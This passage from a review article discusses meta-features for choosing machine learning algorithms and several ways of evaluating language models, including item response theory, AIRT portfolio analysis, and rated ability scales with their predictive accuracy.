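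This result favours the fixed list, but the comparison was uneven. The list included nearly all the available classifiers, while the landmarker-based search had to use a single combination from a single dataset.

### Where selection has worked

Meta-features are more useful for narrowing a search than for picking one winner. In Alcobaça and de Carvalho's main experiment, a random forest predicted how well each of 208 combinations (13 data preparation options with 16 classifiers) would score on the new dataset. The search then kept only the few per cent with the highest predicted scores.

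| Combinations kept | Reduction in running time | Result after ten hours, compared with the full search |
|---|---|---|
| Best 5%, about ten | 89% | No significant difference |
| Best 1%, about two | 98% | Significantly worse |

Both shortlists gave significantly better results than the full search after 30 minutes and after an hour, because the full search had spent much of that time on weak combinations. The shortlist of two was already ahead after ten minutes.

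This is a useful saving, but it's unclear how much of it comes from the new dataset's meta-features. The random forest also received each combination's past scores on the training datasets. These scores are the same for every new dataset, and they were the most useful group of inputs. Three classifiers that combine many trees (gradient boosting, extra trees and AdaBoost) made up 60% of the recommendations. A fixed list of the ten combinations with the best past averages might have saved nearly as much time, but the experiment did not include one.

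The saving also gave little advantage when Alcobaça and de Carvalho added shortlists to Auto-sklearn, which already searches more efficiently than random search. With an hour per dataset, Auto-sklearn was significantly better with shortlists on three of the 40 datasets and significantly worse on five.

A selector has a better chance when it can learn from many similar datasets. Carlos Soares observed in 2009 that much of the evidence on algorithm selection came from only about 100 datasets. *Meta-QSAR* (Olier, Sadawi and colleagues, 2017) used 2,764, all from drug research. Each dataset covered one target, usually a protein, and the task was to predict how strongly different chemical compounds act on it.

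The study compared 52 combinations of regression algorithm and chemical description. The baseline was the best combination on average, a random forest that used a standard "fingerprint" of each molecule. The selectors used meta-features of the data and of the protein, such as its sequence length. Every selector had a lower mean error than the baseline except one that copied the ranking from the single most similar dataset.

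This is good evidence that selection can beat a strong default, but similarities between proteins may have improved the result. The targets included 468 groups of closely related proteins, the largest with 21 members, and Olier and colleagues used these groups as meta-features. Their ten-fold cross-validation can also leave a protein's relatives in the training data. The result is therefore most relevant to new proteins with well-studied relatives, which are common in drug research. Proteins from unfamiliar families would be a harder test.

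Among current models for tables, the strongest evidence for selection still comes from the choice between TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6. Using a single meta-feature, Herre and colleagues picked the better model for about three quarters of the datasets, with a 95% interval of 65% to 88%, though these figures are optimistic for the reason given earlier. The meta-feature helped less in predicting the size of the difference, lowering the average error only from 0.212 to 0.195.

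Even if a selector does well on average, a wrong choice can greatly lower performance on a particular dataset. On one of Alcobaça and de Carvalho's 40 datasets, Auto-sklearn had a mean F1 score of 0.999 with its full range of algorithms and 0.766 with the shortlist. More search time can't make up for leaving a good algorithm off the shortlist.

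## Can language models be described in the same way?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text that can answer questions on almost any subject. Researchers compare language models much like learning algorithms, by averaging their scores on benchmarks. But a learning algorithm is trained anew on each dataset, whereas the same trained language model answers every question. The properties worth measuring are therefore those of the questions, such as how much chemistry each one requires.

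A shortage of data limits research on meta-features. TabArena, for example, has only 51 datasets. Studying language models eases this shortage because a model can answer thousands of questions, and each answer is a separate result.

### The case against a single score

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The same program would have been much more accurate on a test with only light-skinned faces.

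They also describe a system that was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, but missed several cancers that all six found. The overall score did not show that the radiologists and the system could usefully check each other.

Burnell and colleagues recommend labelling each test question with properties likely to affect performance, breaking results down by those properties, and publishing every system's result on every question. According to an analysis they cite, only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They acknowledge that labelling takes a lot of work and that small subsets can produce chance findings, so they advise choosing the properties in advance where possible. A later paper, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, also calls for publishing results on each question and supports this with an archive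 of 10 million responses to 155,000 questions.

### Difficulty from right and wrong answers

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, needs no labels. It infers how hard each question is from who gets it right. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing correctly.

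Suppose a model has an ability of 1, and the questions are open-ended, with a = 1 and c = 0. The model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3. On a benchmark with 80 of the easier questions and 20 of the harder ones, its expected accuracy is 61%. With 20 of the easier questions and 80 of the harder ones, its expected accuracy is 24%, even though its ability is still 1.

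Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so software estimates them together by looking for the values that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers.

Only the difference θ − b affects the probability, so adding 2 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every probability the same. Researchers must therefore choose a zero point by convention. They often use the average ability of the models tested, so all the numbers shift when stronger models join. This shift is harmless because researchers can realign the scales using questions that both groups of models have answered.

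A more serious problem arises if different questions are hard for newer models than for older ones. Suppose long calculations are harder than obscure historical dates for older models, and the reverse is true for newer models. Then no single order of difficulty fits both. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) warns that estimates of this kind depend on assumptions about the structure of ability and on the range of models used to make them.

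One remedy is to estimate several abilities for each model. *SkillEval* (2026) does this by combining the models' answers with a table of the skills each question requires. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated detailed abilities for 41 models on one mathematics benchmark and used them to predict which questions each model would answer correctly on another. The average area under the ROC curve for these predictions was between 0.77 and 0.86, compared with 0.5 for both overall accuracy and item response theory with a single ability.

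However, any method that has one number for the model and no information about the new questions scores 0.5, because it has to make the same prediction for all of them. The comparison shows that information about the questions helps, but it doesn't show how many abilities a model needs.

### Item response theory for algorithm portfolios

Earlier researchers applied item response theory to learning algorithms by treating the algorithms as students and the rows of one dataset as exam questions. *Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory* (Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles, 2023) extends this approach to collections of datasets and reverses the roles. Its method, AIRT, treats the datasets as students and the algorithms as questions.

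Each algorithm then has a curve that relates its performance to how hard the datasets are. AIRT uses it to describe three properties:

- The difficulty limit is how hard a dataset the algorithm can handle.
- Consistency is high if the algorithm performs about equally well on easy and hard datasets. An algorithm that always does badly is also consistent.
- An algorithm is anomalous if it does better on datasets that are hard for the rest of the portfolio.

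An anomalous algorithm may have a poor average score and still be valuable in a portfolio, like some of the irreplaceable models on TabArena.

AIRT doesn't need meta-features, which saves computation and avoids arbitrary choices about what to measure. But because it calculates a dataset's difficulty from the scores of the algorithms in the portfolio, it can't show which property makes a dataset hard, or how hard a new dataset is before anyone has run algorithms on it.

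### Rating what each question demands

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026; preprint 2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the questions directly by rating each one on 18 scales from 0 to 5+. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A 19th measure, unguessability, records how hard the answer is to guess.

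For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. As a rule of thumb, each further level on any scale means about a tenth as many people could answer the question. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using written descriptions and examples of each level. Fifteen language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek then answered the questions.

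To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions at each level, leave out those with a higher demand on any other scale, and calculate the share the model answers correctly. They fit a falling curve to these shares. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it is right half the time. The 18 abilities form its ability profile.

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the 699 questions at level 5 each appeared 500 times, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because the share of questions it answered correctly at each level would not change.

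The ability depends more on the benchmark than this example suggests. Suppose a model answers 60% of level-4 science questions correctly if they require little else, but only 30% if they also require level-4 mathematics. If half the questions require the mathematics, its success rate at level 4 is 45%. Removing those questions raises the rate to 60%, and the model's estimated ability in science rises too. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that the estimates depend on how demands are correlated in their collection.

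The ratings do help to explain results that seem contradictory. These are the accuracies of DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B on four benchmarks that all supposedly test reasoning:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Little reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | More reasoning |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | The most reasoning |

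The model's abilities on the three main reasoning scales are between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while the demands of OlymMATH Hard questions often reach 4 or 5.

Zhou and colleagues also found that none of their 20 benchmarks measured only what its designers intended. To qualify, a benchmark had to cover a wide range of levels on the intended scales and stay low on the others. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, varied mainly in how much attention its questions required. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Benchmark Profiling*. They disabled the parameters most important for each of ten abilities in three models, measured the effect on ten benchmarks, and found that most of the benchmarks drew on several abilities.

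### Are the ratings reliable?

Five of the authors checked GPT-4o's ratings on 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each question. They settled their larger disagreements by discussion and the rest by majority vote. They measured agreement with an index that is normally

1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance if raters chose levels at random).

GPT-4o's average agreement with the human consensus was 0.86, above the 0.7 that researchers usually consider good, but that threshold is lenient. With six equally likely levels, random choice has a variance of 2.92. Two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, so their agreement is still 0.83. GPT-4o could be one level off on four out of five questions and still average 0.86.

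The human ratings are also imperfect, because the raters were authors of the study and some questions were beyond their expertise. The ratings are probably good enough to separate easy questions from hard ones, but a difference of one level on a single question means little.

GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, even when Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis with question ratings from DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o was predictable because its ratings reflected what was difficult for GPT-4o itself. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the human consensus was 0.83. Ratings from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model with an agreement of 0.74, gave somewhat worse predictions.

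### Do they predict better than an average?

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each language model to predict from the 19 measures whether the model would answer a question correctly. They tested each forest on new questions from familiar tasks, on held-out tasks, and on held-out benchmarks. The last test is the hardest, for the same reason that selectors do worse when researchers hold out whole groups of related problems. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the 15 models with more weight for the more accurate models.

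| Basis for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One rating of difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Six of the 19 measures | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All 19 measures | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The 19 measures clearly predict better than an average, but an average always scores 0.50 on this metric, so the second row is a fairer comparison. There, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, this one rating achieves about four fifths of the 19 measures' improvement over 0.50.

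They also compared their method with a language model they had trained on the question text to predict the same results. It scored 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.79 on new ones, so the advantage of the 19 measures is small. But the 19 measures gave more trustworthy probabilities. On new tasks, their predicted chances of success differed from the actual rates by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.08 for the language model. Training on the measures also took about four seconds, while training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

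These predictions come from the random forest, not from the ability profiles. Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that uses only a model's profile and the question's ratings. For each scale, it applies the logistic function to ability minus demand, much as item response theory does, and then averages the results. The best version scored 0.76, only slightly above the single difficulty rating on familiar tasks. The profiles are therefore more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

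As with learning algorithms, predicting whether a model will succeed is different from choosing between models. The profiles suggest that the best model sometimes depends on the question. Larger models tend to have higher abilities on the knowledge scales, while models trained to reason step by step, including some small ones, do better on the reasoning scales. Zhou and colleagues propose using the ratings to send each question to the most suitable model, but their experiments did not test this.

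### Do the scales keep up with better models?

A question's ratings don't depend on which models exist, and a new model's abilities don't depend on other models' results. This is an advantage over item response theory, in which adding a group of models can change all the other estimates. A new question can also be rated before any model has tried it.

But the predictions were already weaker for the most advanced models in the study. The results for five models on new benchmarks are below. The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

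| Model | One rating of difficulty | Six measures, rated by GPT-4o | 19 measures, rated by DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

For the reasoning models, the 19 ratings from DeepSeek-V3 predicted no better than one rating of difficulty. Six measures did better for o1, although this result may be slightly optimistic because Zhou and colleagues chose the six using all the benchmarks. The model using all 19 ratings may have overfitted, since the 16,108 questions come from only 20 benchmarks, which is still too little data.

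Zhou and colleagues also point to a shortage of very hard questions. OpenAI o1, the strongest of the 15 models, answered 84% of the questions correctly. The scales stop at 5+, and some of o1's abilities are above 5. Those values are extrapolated, partly by assuming that every model's success rate falls to zero by level 20. Measuring stronger models will require harder questions and more levels.

Even the existing levels may not be fixed. A question becomes less unusual once it spreads across the internet, so its rating on that scale should fall. Replacing GPT-4o with a better rater could also change the ratings, and old and new abilities would then not be comparable unless someone re-rated the old questions.

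Other researchers have begun to reuse and extend the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to choose small sets of questions for cheaper testing, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes measuring models' propensities as well as their capabilities. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to replace the rule of thumb behind the levels with estimates of how many people could answer each question. If p is the share of the world's population that could, the level is

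L = −log_B(p),

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in 1,000 could answer is at level 3. But the available results come from particular groups of people, such as those who took a certain exam. A language model has to estimate how everyone else would have done.
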